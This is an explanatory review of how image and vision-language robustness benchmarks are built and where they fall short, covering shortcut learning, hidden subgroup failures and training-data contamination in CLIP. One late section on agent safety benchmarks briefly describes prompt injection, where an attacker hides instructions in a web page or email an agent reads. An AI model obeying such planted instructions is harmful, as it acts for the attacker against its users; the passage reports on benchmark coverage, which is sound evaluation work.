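The corruptions in ImageNet-C are types of noise, blur, weather and digital distortion. WILDS, released in 2021, uses natural shifts instead. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) describes it as ten real-world datasets, including satellite images and tissue slides. Miller and colleagues took their tissue images and wildlife photographs from WILDS. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) uses artificial changes, as ImageNet-C does, but many more of them. It tests vision-language models, which take an image and a written question as input and answer in text.

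| Benchmark | Task | Changes | Examples of what is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | Naming the object in a photograph | 15 distortions at 5 strengths (75 settings) | Flipped pictures, new cameras, new places |
| WILDS | Ten tasks, including tumour detection and species recognition | New hospitals, regions and cameras, among others | Any single distortion in isolation |
| VLM-RobustBench | Multiple-choice questions about a picture | 42 distortions at 3 strengths and 7 on-off changes (133 settings) | Changes to the wording of the question |

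The VLM-RobustBench results show that a benchmark with a shorter list of changes can miss the most damaging ones. On MMBench, a set of questions that mostly require looking at the picture, the model Qwen3-VL-4B lost more than a tenth of its accuracy in only 5 of the 133 settings, and in the worst it lost 26.3 percentage points. A smaller benchmark of 15 settings, chosen at random from the 133, would have a 54% chance of including none of those five.

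Designers also have to decide how strong each change should be, and how severe a change looks to a person is a poor guide to how much it affects a model. Heavy darkening of the picture lowered the average MMBench score of nine models by 1.6 points, while mild glass blur, which looks like a view through frosted glass, lowered it by 8.1. Turning the picture upside down lowered scores more than 39 of the 42 distortions did at full strength. Only upsampling, elastic distortion and zoom blur lowered them more. ImageNet-C includes elastic distortion and zoom blur, but not upsampling or flips.

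Saxena and colleagues conclude that these models depend heavily on orientation, but some of the drop in scores may come from the questions. If a question asks which object is above another, turning the picture upside down changes the correct answer. Inverting the colours, which lowered MMBench scores by 10.1 points, likewise changes the correct answer to a question about what colour something is. A change belongs in a robustness test only if the correct answer stays the same or the benchmark makers update it.

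The choice of task can matter as much as the choice of distortion. Under the worst distortion setting, Molmo2-8B's score fell by 33.9 points on MMBench but only 5.6 on MMMU-Pro, a set of professional-level questions. Saxena and colleagues ran both tests without the pictures and found that seeing the picture added 48.4 points to the model's MMBench score but only 7.4 to its MMMU-Pro score. The worst setting therefore removed similar shares of the picture's contribution, 70% on MMBench and 76% on MMMU-Pro, so the smaller drop on MMMU-Pro doesn't show greater robustness.

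### Whether robustness to one change carries over to another

A short list of changes would matter less if models that handle one kind of change could usually handle others. Taori and colleagues checked this by running their ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. Models with effective robustness to artificial changes often had little or none to natural ones.

*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* reports that the natural shifts in WILDS also caused large losses for methods that excelled on synthetic tasks. *ODP Bench* (2025) reports that most methods for estimating a model's accuracy on new data ranked models well under artificial corruptions but generally failed under natural shifts. This is evidence about the estimation methods and only indirectly about the models, but it means that a method validated on computer-made fog may not detect a drop in a model's accuracy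 when a hospital changes scanners.

Natural shifts also differ from one another. *OoD Bench* (2022) separates *diversity shift*, in which new kinds of input appear, from *correlation shift*, in which a cue's relationship with the correct answer changes. Moving from photographs to sketches is mainly a diversity shift. The standard example of a correlation shift is Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits coloured red or green. Each colour goes with one label in some parts of the data and with the opposite label in others, so a model that learned to use colour fails when the relationship flips. *OoD Bench* notes that research had long concentrated on datasets dominated by diversity shift.

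### Ordinary training in DomainBed

*Domain generalisation* is the study of how to train models for conditions they haven't seen. Researchers train a model on data from several "domains" and test it on another. In PACS, a widely used dataset, the domains are photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. Ordinary training pools the training domains and minimises the average error. Specialised methods add a step meant to find what stays the same across domains. For example, CORAL pushes the model's internal features towards the same means and covariances in every domain. Invariant risk minimisation is meant to learn features for which the same final classifier is best in every domain.

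By 2020 there were dozens of such methods, many with reported gains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspected that the comparisons were unfair because of how researchers tuned each method's settings (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020). Researchers normally tune a model on spare data from the same source as the test data. In domain generalisation that source is supposed to be unknown, and some researchers didn't report how they had chosen their settings. Their methods could therefore have gained an advantage from being tuned on the test data.

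Their test suite, DomainBed, gave nine methods, including ordinary training, the same networks and the same amount of tuning on seven datasets. Each method got 20 random combinations of settings for each test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz then selected among the 20 by three rules:

- accuracy on spare data from the training domains
- accuracy on a training domain left out of training, averaged over each domain in turn
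- accuracy on spare data from the test domain, which they included for comparison and did not consider a valid method

The whole study was repeated three times with new random choices, for a total of 45,900 trained networks. No specialised method did clearly better than ordinary training across the datasets.

Ordinary training beat the best published results on four datasets, including PACS, where it scored 85.7% against 84.5%. This comparison is less fair than the one within DomainBed because most earlier work on PACS used a smaller network.

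Newer methods have improved slightly on ordinary training. In the PACS results reported in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), ordinary training averages 83.8% and the other methods range from 81.1% to 87.3%. The best of them, GMoE, divides its work among several subnetworks, so its lead may come partly from the network's design. On sketches, GMoE scores 76.7% and ordinary training 77.1%, so GMoE's higher average comes from the other three domains.

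The DomainBed result could mean that the specialised methods don't work, or that the domains in the tests differ too little for the methods to help. Some evidence favours the second explanation. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) measured the differences between domains in standard tests and found the domains poorly separated. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) points to a theoretical result that ordinary training can give the best possible worst-case performance when the test domain is a mixture of the training domains.

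### Tests in which the shortcut still works

A shortcut is a cue that goes with the right answer in the training data but may not do so elsewhere. Suppose a model sorts pictures into two classes and can use two cues, a stable one that is right 80% of the time everywhere and a shortcut that is right 95% of the time in training. The table shows what happens if the shortcut's reliability changes in the test.

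| How often the shortcut is right | Accuracy using only the shortcut | Accuracy using only the stable cue |
|---|---|---|
| 95% (as in training) | 95% | 80% |
| 85% | 85% | 80% |
| 60% | 60% | 80% |
| 30% | 30% | 80% |

If the shortcut is right 85% of the time in the test, the model that uses it still scores higher than the other model, even though its accuracy has dropped ten points and the other model's has not dropped. If the shortcut is right 30% of the time, the model that uses it does worse than a coin toss. The two models score the same when the shortcut is right 80% of the time. A test can therefore expose the shortcut without making it wrong more often than right, as long as the shortcut becomes less reliable than the stable cue.

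A model that learns both cues and weighs them by how reliable they were in training will follow the shortcut whenever the two disagree, so it gives the same answers as a model that uses the shortcut alone. Ordinary training rewards this behaviour, and so does a test at 85%.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that many well-known OOD tests are like the 85% case. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on a shortcut. An earlier workshop paper, Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo's *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (2024), states the requirement in words: outside the training distribution, the shortcut's correlation with the answer must reverse, or its signal must become weak enough relative to the noise.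 In the example, "weak enough" means that the shortcut is right less than 80% of the time.

Salaudeen and colleagues also prove that accuracy on the line disappears when the conditions hold, and the table suggests why. The model with the higher ID accuracy also has the higher OOD accuracy at 85%, but it has the lower OOD accuracy at 60% and 30%. If ID and OOD accuracy rise together in a tight line on a test, then the test is probably not exposing shortcuts, and they call it misspecified for that purpose.

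Their audit covered datasets from DomainBed and WILDS, and most still showed accuracy on the line. They list the few that meet the conditions and suggest ways to find more, such as looking for events like a pandemic that changed how cues relate to outcomes without any researcher arranging it.

A weak or missing line doesn't by itself show that a shortcut fails in the test. The line can be weak or missing for other reasons, as with Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10, and a test set full of wrong labels would have no line either. Preferring benchmarks without accuracy on the line is therefore a useful first filter, but someone still has to identify the shortcut and check that it fails in the test.

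*Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, describes a study of models trained to recognise a collapsed lung in chest X-rays. Many of the X-rays with a collapsed lung also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat the condition after diagnosis. The models used the tube as a cue. Such a model could miss patients who have not yet been diagnosed, who need it most.

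Testing the model at a second hospital might not reveal this fault. Doctors there also treat collapsed lungs with chest tubes, so the shortcut would work on that hospital's existing X-rays too, even though the scanners and patients are different. A test that could reveal the fault needs X-rays of collapsed lungs taken before treatment, which nobody would know to collect unless they already suspected the tube.

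When a test does make the shortcut fail, specialised training methods help only somewhat. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added artificial shortcuts to clinical data. Specialised methods clearly beat ordinary training only when the shortcut was extremely strong. Models trained the ordinary way then relied on it completely and did worse than chance once it flipped, but the specialised methods still did much worse than a model trained on data without the shortcut. The training examples may matter more than the method. In the TCRI paper's experiments with coloured digits, adding a training domain in which colour indicated the usual label left worst-case accuracy far below the median. When colour in the added domain mostly indicated the opposite label, the gap was much smaller.

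Text benchmarks have the same problem. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) examined how well out-of-distribution (OOD) tests for question answering measure robustness to shortcuts that models were already known to use, and found that the tests differed vastly.

### OODSelect and failures inside a test set

Even when a test includes cases where a shortcut fails, the average score can hide those failures. The shortcut in the case above, which is right 85% of the time, could be right on 95% of the pictures in a group that makes up 80% of the test, and on only 45% of the other 20%. The model using the stable cue would then be 35 points ahead on the smaller group but 5 points behind on the whole test.

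Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, built a method called OODSelect to look for such groups without knowing in advance what sets them apart. They train a large number of models on the same data, from 710 to 4,200 depending on the dataset. They measure each model's ID accuracy and record which items in the OOD test it gets right. They then search for a subset of a chosen size *S* on which higher ID accuracy goes with lower OOD accuracy:

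$$\min_{s\in[0,1]^d}\ \text{corr}\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}},\ \text{acc}^{\,s}_{\text{OOD}}\big)+\lambda\,\big(S-\lVert s\rVert_1\big)^2$$

Here *d* is the number of items in the test, and *s* gives each item a weight between 0 (left out) and 1 (included). The first term is the correlation, across models, between ID accuracy and accuracy on the selected items. The second is a penalty that keeps the total weight close to *S*. An optimiser adjusts the weights step by step to minimise the sum.

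For each dataset, the table shows the largest subset the paper lists with a Pearson correlation of −0.3 or lower, and that subset's Spearman (rank) correlation.

| Dataset | What is new in the test | Pearson, whole test | Share of test in subset | Pearson, subset | Spearman, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Hospital | 0.85 | 77% | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | Demographic groups | 0.98 | 47% | −0.96 | −0.73 |
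| Camelyon, hospital 5 (tumours) | Hospital | 0.80 | 41% | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| VLCS (objects) | Picture collection | 0.95 | 30% | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Camelyon, hospital 4 (tumours) | Hospital | 0.99 | 27% | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife) | Camera location | 0.89 | 25% | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS (objects) | Sketches | 0.81 | 6% | −0.30 | 0.35 |

The chest X-ray subset is the only one that makes up more than half of its test. The results for CivilComments are also strong, and cover nearly half the data. The finding is much weaker for PACS and for Camelyon's hospital 5. Salaudeen and colleagues used Spearman correlations to check that a few unusual models weren't producing the pattern, and considered their conclusions unchanged. But the check doesn't support those conclusions for these two subsets, because the Spearman correlation and the original one have opposite signs.

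### Could the search create these subsets by chance?

A search through tens of thousands of items can find patterns that mean very little, even when they hold on a large subset. Suppose the two models from the example are tested on 1,000 pictures, the shortcut is right 85% of the time, and the models' errors are independent. On average, both models get 680 pictures right, only the shortcut model gets another 170, only the stable model gets another 120, and both miss 30. Removing 60 of the 170 pictures that only the shortcut model got right leaves 940, on which the stable model leads by 800 correct answers to 790. The ranking has reversed on 94% of the test, even though these pictures need not have anything in common.

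Salaudeen and colleagues guarded against chance results by splitting the models into three groups. They ran the search on 60% of the models, used another 20% to choose among its results, and calculated the final correlations on the last 20%. A subset that only reflected accidents in the first group should not show a negative correlation in the last. Since similar networks make similar mistakes, they also searched with some families of networks and tested on others. The negative correlations changed in strength, but the conclusions held.

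They also compared their subsets with random ones of the same size, on which the correlation usually stayed strongly positive. Another comparison used the items that models got wrong most often, which should have given the same result if OODSelect were merely collecting hard or mislabelled items. The correlation on these items was usually near zero, although it reached −0.44 for one subset size in the chest X-ray data and −0.51 for one in the data from Camelyon's hospital 5. Finally, they ran the search separately for each subset size and found that the selected subsets overlapped more than arbitrary selections would.

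These checks make it unlikely that the subsets depend on quirks of particular models. They don't show that the items form a recognisable group that will turn up again, because the researchers held out models but not items. In the example with 1,000 pictures, any new model that used the same shortcut would fail on the same pictures, so the reversed ranking would pass a test on held-out models too. The researchers could also run the search on ID data, where no shift has taken place. If it found equally large subsets there, the shift couldn't be the cause.

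Better evidence comes from what the selected items have in common. In the wildlife data, the selected pictures include partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while those left out show bobcats in the centre of the frame in daylight. Of the X-rays in the selected subset, 68% were labelled "Pleural Other" (an abnormality of the lung's lining), compared with 61% in the full test. The difference is statistically significant but small, as expected when the subset is most of the test. Salaudeen and colleagues also had AI models describe the subsets, for example as "frost; motion blur" for the wildlife pictures, and found the descriptions inconsistent.

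In *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, an MIT article, Jarvis quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best model on average could be the worst for 6% to 75% of new data. A negative correlation alone doesn't establish this. With a correlation of −0.3, ID accuracy accounts for only 9% of the variation in accuracy on the subset, so the best model overall may still do reasonably well there. Among vision-language models tested without further training, though, accuracy on the ID data and on the selected items rose together, with correlations from 0.62 to 1.00. Salaudeen and colleagues don't take this as evidence of robustness, because neither set was in-distribution for those models, or both were if the models had been trained on the public datasets.

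### Whether a test needs a harmful shortcut

One reply to both papers is that a test without a harmful shortcut may still represent the shifts a system will encounter. If a cue works in every hospital where a model is used, ignoring it only makes the model less accurate. On this view, a correlation that holds across the whole OOD test isn't spurious. Salaudeen and colleagues discuss this position and attribute it to a 2022 study by Wenzel and others.

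A simulation in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) compared a model trained only on a causal feature with one trained on all the features. The model trained on all the features predicted better on the test data when the non-causal features kept their relationship with the outcome, but the causal model did better when that relationship flipped. According to the paper, changes in that relationship were minimal in the datasets Nastl and Hardt examined in 2024, which suggests that real data often shifts without making non-causal features misleading.

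Whether a test is adequate depends on the claim attached to its score. A test across several hospitals can support a claim about accuracy at similar hospitals, whether or not the test contains a harmful shortcut. Without one, it can't support a claim that the model ignores shortcuts, or show the value of a method designed to remove them. Calling both claims "OOD robustness" makes them easy to confuse.

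The reply is also less convincing when the mistakes fall mainly on a minority. The OODSelect team points out that a link between gender and occupation may appear in both the training data and every natural test set. A system that uses this link would score well on average while making more mistakes about people who don't fit the pattern. A larger test of the same kind would only measure that average more precisely, so finding the problem requires scoring the system separately on those people.

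### Missing changes in agent benchmarks

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 40 safety benchmarks for AI agents published between April 2023 and March 2026. It sorted risks into ten categories and recorded whether each benchmark treated a category as its main subject, touched on it or left it out. None had robustness as its main subject, and the review calls robustness "effectively unbenchmarked".

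That conclusion depends partly on how the review defines its categories. Its robustness category covers actions based on invented facts, errors that grow from one step to the next, and behaviour that changes when the input changes slightly. *Prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads, has a separate category with several benchmarks. One of these, AgentDojo, measures how well agents do their ordinary tasks with and without an attack, which would count as a robustness test under a broader definition. The review also excluded benchmarks that measure only task performance, so it would not have counted a test of whether agents still finish ordinary work after a software tool changes.

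The first author assigned the categories, and three language models then checked them for mistakes. The models suggested no change to 99.1% of the entries, but Li and colleagues warn that this check isn't the same as independent coding by a second person, since the models were given the original answers. The main finding is probably more reliable than the finer ratings, because a missing primary subject is hard to overlook in 40 papers.

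The test environments also leave out the move from a test setting to real work, which every deployed agent goes through. Of the 40 benchmarks, 34 use a sandbox, an isolated environment with real or imitation tools, and only one uses live systems. Li and colleagues report higher rates of unsafe behaviour on more realistic benchmarks than on less realistic ones that test similar risks.

They also ran twelve models on four of the benchmarks to see whether the rankings agreed. In one benchmark, users ask for harmful actions. Two others use prompt injection, and the fourth gives agents an incentive to break rules. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings match and 0 when there is no overall agreement, was 0.10. Twelve models are too few to rule out some agreement, but the result gives a buyer no reason to assume an agent that refuses harmful requests will also ignore malicious instructions in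 an email.

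## Training data that already contains the test conditions

A test that is out-of-distribution (OOD) for one model can be familiar to another that learned from different data. ImageNet-Sketch is a set of about 51,000 black-and-white sketches of the objects in ImageNet. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) estimates that at least 0.4% of ImageNet's training pictures, or about 5,000, are *renditions*, meaning drawings, paintings, clip art and similar images. The share is at least 7.9%, or about 16 million pictures, in a deduplicated version of LAION, a collection of images from the web. A model trained on LAION has therefore seen millions of pictures in the style of ImageNet-Sketch or related styles, while one trained on ImageNet has seen few.

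Training data can overlap with a test in two ways. In *sample contamination*, the training data contains test items or near copies of them. In *domain contamination*, it contains other items of the kind that the test treats as new. For example, if a test treats sketches as new and includes one of a violin, a copy of that sketch in the training data is sample contamination, while training sketches of dogs and teapots are domain contamination.

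Memorising the test sketches and learning from other sketches undermine different claims. If a model has memorised the test sketches, its score doesn't even show that it can recognise sketches, because it may do worse on new ones. A model that has learned from other sketches may be good at recognising them, but its score doesn't show how it would handle a style it had never seen.

### Copies of test pictures

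Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025), in *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, used a CLIP model to turn each picture into a list of numbers (an embedding), then compared the lists to find copies. They counted two pictures as identical if their cosine similarity, which has a maximum of 1, was at least 0.98, and as nearly identical if it was between 0.95 and 0.98. By this measure, LAION contained 1.8% of the pictures in Flickr30k (a captioning dataset), 4.6% of ImageNet's test pictures and 10.7% of those in OpenImages. The true figures are probably higher, because a threshold of 0.95 caught only 16% of copies when the researchers flipped, cropped, recoloured or otherwise altered them.

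They then tested OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, trained on LAION. It correctly labelled 67.7% of the 2,281 ImageNet pictures with a nearly identical match in its training data and 53.5% of the rest. Yet its score on the whole test was 54.2%, only 0.6 points higher than without the leaked pictures. If a share *c* of the test has leaked, the effect on the total is

$$A_{\text{all}} - A_{\text{clean}} = c\,(A_{\text{leaked}} - A_{\text{clean}})$$

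Here *c* is 4.6% and the difference in brackets is 14.1 points, which gives 0.6 points. Even if the model had labelled every leaked picture correctly, the total would have been about 2.1 points too high. Leaks of this size could reverse the order of two closely matched models, but they couldn't produce a lead of 20 or 30 points.

The 14-point difference may not come from memorisation either. OpenCLIP correctly labelled only 60.2% of the 271 pictures with an identical match, although an exact copy should be easier to remember than a near copy. That figure has a margin of error of about six points, but it suggests that pictures with close matches on the web may be easy for any model because they show common objects from typical angles.

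Leakage can also lower a score. Ramos and colleagues found 789 pictures that are in both ImageNet's training set and its validation set, 778 of them with different labels in the two sets. ResNet-50, a standard classifier trained on ImageNet, got 29% of those 778 right and all 11 whose labels matched. They conclude that the model had memorised the training labels, so its answers were marked wrong when they differed from the validation labels. Without the duplicates, its overall accuracy rose by 0.8 points. In a robustness benchmark, a reference score that is too low makes the drop under changed conditions look smaller than it is.

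### Removing pictures that resemble the test

Copies of test images can't fully explain CLIP's lead on OOD tests, which is much larger than a few points. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) asked whether the lead came from a wider group of training images that closely resembled the test images. They had good reason to suspect this, because LAION had near duplicates of 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, while ImageNet's training set had near duplicates of only 0.04% of them. CLIP correctly labelled up to 69% of the sketches that had a near duplicate in its training data, but only 35% of those least similar to anything in it.

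The researchers used ImageNet to decide how much resemblance to allow. For each test picture *t*, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set, and then deleted every LAION picture *x* that was more similar still. With *s* for cosine similarity between embeddings, the rule was to delete *x* if, for any *t* in the test,

$$s(t,x) \;>\; \max_{z\,\in\,\text{ImageNet}} s(t,z)$$

They also added ImageNet's training pictures to the LAION data, so that each test picture had the same closest match in both collections. For ImageNet-Sketch, the rule removed 8.3 million of about 201 million pictures.

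Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed training pictures that were very similar to those in ImageNet-Sketch, then trained a CLIP model from scratch on the remaining data. It scored 44.8% on ImageNet-Sketch, down from 50.2%. The same procedure for ImageNet-R, a test made of renditions, lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 69.5%. A typical ImageNet-trained model with the same ordinary accuracy as the first retrained model would score only about 14% on the sketches, so about 30 points of CLIP's lead remained. The researchers concluded that very similar training pictures were not the main reason for CLIP's performance.

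This is strong evidence against sample contamination as the explanation, but the method could miss domain contamination because the similarity measure mixes content with style. For example, a test sketch of a dog may be more similar to a photograph of a dog in ImageNet than to a sketch of a teapot in LAION, in which case the teapot sketch stays in the training data.

The researchers acknowledged this gap, writing that sketches of other animals and objects had remained and that they did not claim to measure true OOD performance. Measuring it would require a nearly perfect classifier for the whole style and decisions about borderline cases, such as tattoos or small drawings on photographed objects.

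### Removing a whole style

An overlapping team built such classifiers in a 2024 follow-up. One researcher labelled 19,000 random LAION pictures by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous. Pictures that kept their fine texture generally counted as natural, and those with flat or simplified texture as renditions. Two other researchers relabelled 3,000 of them, and the majority label matched the original in 93% of cases.

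The team trained classifiers on 13,000 of the labelled pictures and chose one to find natural images and another to find renditions. They set both to 98% precision, meaning that 98% of the validation pictures a classifier accepted were of the right kind. At that setting, the classifiers accepted only 41% of the natural pictures and 35% of the renditions. This strictness is sensible for building a clean training set, because rejecting a suitable picture only makes the set smaller, while accepting a sketch contaminates it. On separate test pictures, the natural-image classifier's precision was 95%, so some unsuitable pictures probably got through. Any renditions among them would have inflated the model's later score on renditions, and the experiment would have understated the effect of removing the style.

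Mayilvahanan and colleagues ran the classifiers on the pruned data from 2023 and found that renditions still made up at least 6.4% of it. By this count, the pruning had removed only about a quarter of LAION's renditions and left more than 11 million.

They then trained CLIP from scratch on 57 million natural images, and trained other CLIP models on equally large datasets with a different mix of images. They also cleaned the tests, because tests meant for one style included images in other styles. In one painting test, for example, 101 of 1,000 sampled pictures were natural images. The table shows average accuracy on the cleaned tests.

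| Training data (57 million pictures each) | Natural tests | Rendition tests |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| About 44 million natural images and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

The model trained only on natural images did slightly better than the random-sample model on natural tests but less than half as well on renditions. That comparison alone doesn't prove that renditions in the training data caused the gap, because the random sample also contained many ambiguous pictures. The last row is better evidence because its training set had no pictures classed as ambiguous. Renditions replaced 13 million of the natural images, and accuracy on renditions more than doubled. The mix of objects could still have contributed, since the researchers didn't check that natural images and renditions showed the same objects equally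 often.

Cleaning the tests also lowered the renditions score of the model trained only on natural images by more than four points, from 22.0% on the original tests.

All of the CLIP models in this experiment had the same design, ViT-B/32. Results were consistent across training sets of 4 million to 57 million pictures, the largest size tested. On most rendition tests, the model trained on natural images had about 40% of the accuracy of one trained on a random sample of the same size. The researchers therefore expect the result to hold at larger scales, but the original CLIP trained on 400 million pictures, seven times as many as their largest set.

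A score of 17.8% is well above chance, since the rendition tests have from 200 to about 1,000 classes and random guessing would be right at most 0.5% of the time. Models therefore learn something about drawings from natural images. The team also found that models trained on more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on the rendition tests. CLIP transfers some of what it learns to a new style, but much less than its usual scores suggest.

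### Learning a style from related styles

Web data contains many styles, so a model that has never seen a sketch may still have seen clip art or paintings. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues studied this case in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025). They trained CLIP models on natural images mixed with smaller amounts of chosen styles from DomainNet, a collection that includes clip art, infographics, paintings, quick doodles and sketches. They kept the training sets at comparable sizes and tested every model on sketches of the same classes.

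| Added to the natural images | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.5% |
| Four other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| Four other styles, and sketches of some of the other possible answers | 28.1% |
| Four other styles, and sketches of objects that were not possible answers | 36.9% |
| Four other styles, and sketches that included the tested classes | 44.3% |

The four other styles alone closed about 43% of the gap between the lowest and highest scores, so exposure to varied styles helps with an unseen one but doesn't replace examples of that style. It is debatable how new the sketches were, because they share features with doodles and clip art. When the researchers left out the doodles instead and tested on them, the other styles didn't help, and CLIP failed to generalise.

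Adding sketches of some of the other possible answers lowered the score slightly, from 30.1% to 28.1%. Kempf and colleagues suggest this happened because a model that has seen sketches of only some of the possible answers may learn to assume that every sketch shows one of those. Sketches of objects that were not possible answers couldn't teach this shortcut, and they raised the score. So the effect of domain contamination depends on which examples from the new domain are in the training data, and it doesn't always make a score too high.

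Pretraining also makes it harder to compare training methods on DomainBed, where specialised methods had shown no clear advantage over ordinary training. Many newer methods start from a CLIP model, so a higher score may come from CLIP's original training data rather than the method. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) divided the test images in five DomainBed datasets by how closely CLIP's embedding of the image matched its embedding of the correct label before any further training. CLIPood, one of the strongest methods, scored 84.7% on the well-matched images and 57.1% on the poorly matched ones, where it did no better than a combination of older methods (57.2%).

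Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly exploit what the model learned in pretraining. But part of CLIPood's 28-point drop on the poorly matched items must be due to those items being harder, because a model trained on examples from the test domain also dropped 15 points on them, from 91.0% to 75.8%.

A poor match also doesn't show that the training data lacked similar pictures. The researchers searched LAION for the picture most similar to each test item, and similarity predicted accuracy only weakly. Their split therefore shows how well CLIP had learned an item, but can't by itself identify which items were new to it.

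### A test made from unusual distortions

Removing a style from the training data is possible only if the data is public and someone can afford to retrain the model. Another approach is to keep the model and test it on image changes that are unlikely to appear on the web. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *LAION-C* to replace ImageNet-C, whose corruptions have become common in training data. When they searched LAION for the names of those corruptions and related terms, they easily found pictures with similar noise, blur, weather and digital effects.

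LAION-C applies six artificial distortions at five strengths to ImageNet pictures from 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair. The researchers tested 58 vision models and 19 people, who saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to choose a class. For each distortion, the table shows the highest accuracy, averaged over the five strengths, of any model with detailed results and of any person.

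| Distortion | What it does to the picture | Best model | Best person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with a small picture of similar colour | 53.6% | 58.0% |
| Glitched | Shifts parts of the picture and its colour channels | 78.2% | 78.7% |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the picture as short coloured lines | 58.2% | 55.3% |
| Luminance checkerboard | Changes the brightness of squares in a grid | 98.6% | 63.4% |
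| Geometric shapes | Covers the picture with overlapping shapes | 81.0% | 40.4% |
| Stickers | Covers the picture with patches from other pictures | 53.4% | 35.7% |

Across all six distortions, the best model averaged 67.5%, compared with 55.2% for the best human results and 47.0% for the average person. Each participant saw only two distortions, so the 55.2% combines the results of several people. The models' advantage comes from the checkerboard, shapes and stickers. On the other three, the best models and the best people were about equal.

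Whether these results show robustness to unseen conditions depends on how new the distortions were to the models. To measure this, Li and colleagues used the Fréchet distance, which compares two collections of pictures by the mean μ and covariance Σ of features that a neural network extracts from them:

$$\lVert \mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2 + \text{tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

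The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. This is evidence that LAION-C is less like ordinary web pictures than ImageNet-C is. But the measure compares whole collections, so it can't show that LAION has no pictures like those in the test. A set of only fish photographs would also be some distance from LAION, even though LAION has many photographs of fish.

The researchers also took models' lower scores on LAION-C than on ImageNet-C as evidence that LAION-C's distortions were new to the models. This argument is weaker, because the low scores were partly a result of the design. The researchers started with a larger pool of distortions, kept ones that were hard for models in early trials, and then set the highest strength so that either people or a standard model did no better than chance. A distortion can also be hard because it destroys information. An entirely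 black picture is impossible to classify, even for a model trained on black pictures.

In the same study, Li and colleagues separated these causes better by fine-tuning a large model on more than 336,000 other ImageNet pictures with the same six distortions. On vertical lines at full strength, its accuracy rose from 19.4% to 90.0%. Most of the information was therefore still in the pictures, and the model had failed mainly because it had not learned to use it. On the strongest mosaics, accuracy rose only from 14.7% to 47.7%, so lost information may explain more of the original failure. The researchers warn that the fine-tuned model probably relied on cues that people wouldn't use.

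A model's training method can also make a distortion familiar even if the data contains no examples of it. The two best models overall were trained partly by filling in hidden parts of pictures, and Li and colleagues suggest that this may help when shapes or stickers cover an object. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the larger of the two BEiT-v2 models in the study was also trained this way and scored 43.8% on stickers but only 11.8% on shapes.

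Some models also seem to have used the background. At full strength, the stickers hide about 92% of the object, yet some models can still name it correctly from its surroundings. This shortcut would fail if the object were somewhere unusual.

ImageNet-C still has some use for ranking models, because its rankings mostly agree with LAION-C's. Among 40 models that scored at least 60% on ImageNet-C, Kendall's τ between the two benchmarks was 0.66, which means they put about 83% of model pairs in the same order if there are no ties.

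A harder problem is that few systems will ever have to recognise a boat in a mosaic. DeepBench, from *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025), instead uses a language model to propose realistic corruptions for a particular use. Its tests in six application areas found large differences in robustness. Realistic corruptions are more relevant to a buyer, but also more likely to be in the training data. For ordinary photographs, a benchmark designer may therefore have to choose between realism and novelty. The choice may be easier in specialised fields whose pictures rarely appear online.

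### Training on the expected conditions

One reply to these studies is that it is fine to train a system on the conditions it will face. If a delivery robot has to work in fog, its makers should train it on pictures taken in fog. Robustness to a stated set of changes doesn't require those changes to be new to the system. In the fine-tuning experiment on LAION-C, average accuracy on stickers rose from 24.6% to 67.4%, while accuracy on undistorted pictures barely changed, from 99.8% to 99.2%. The fine-tuned model is therefore the better choice for classifying pictures covered in stickers.

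The same reasoning applies to CLIP. The model trained on a random sample of LAION scored 39.6% on renditions. Despite domain contamination, that score is a reasonable estimate of how well the model recognises objects in similar drawings and paintings, provided that few of the test pictures were in its training data.

The dispute is about whether CLIP's results on sketches are also evidence that it can cope with kinds of pictures it has never seen, as many people had thought, perhaps including images from a new medical scanner. The 17.8% score of the model trained only on natural images is more relevant to that claim, because that model had seen few if any renditions. But that score reflects only one change of style, and a new scanner could lower the score by much more or much less.

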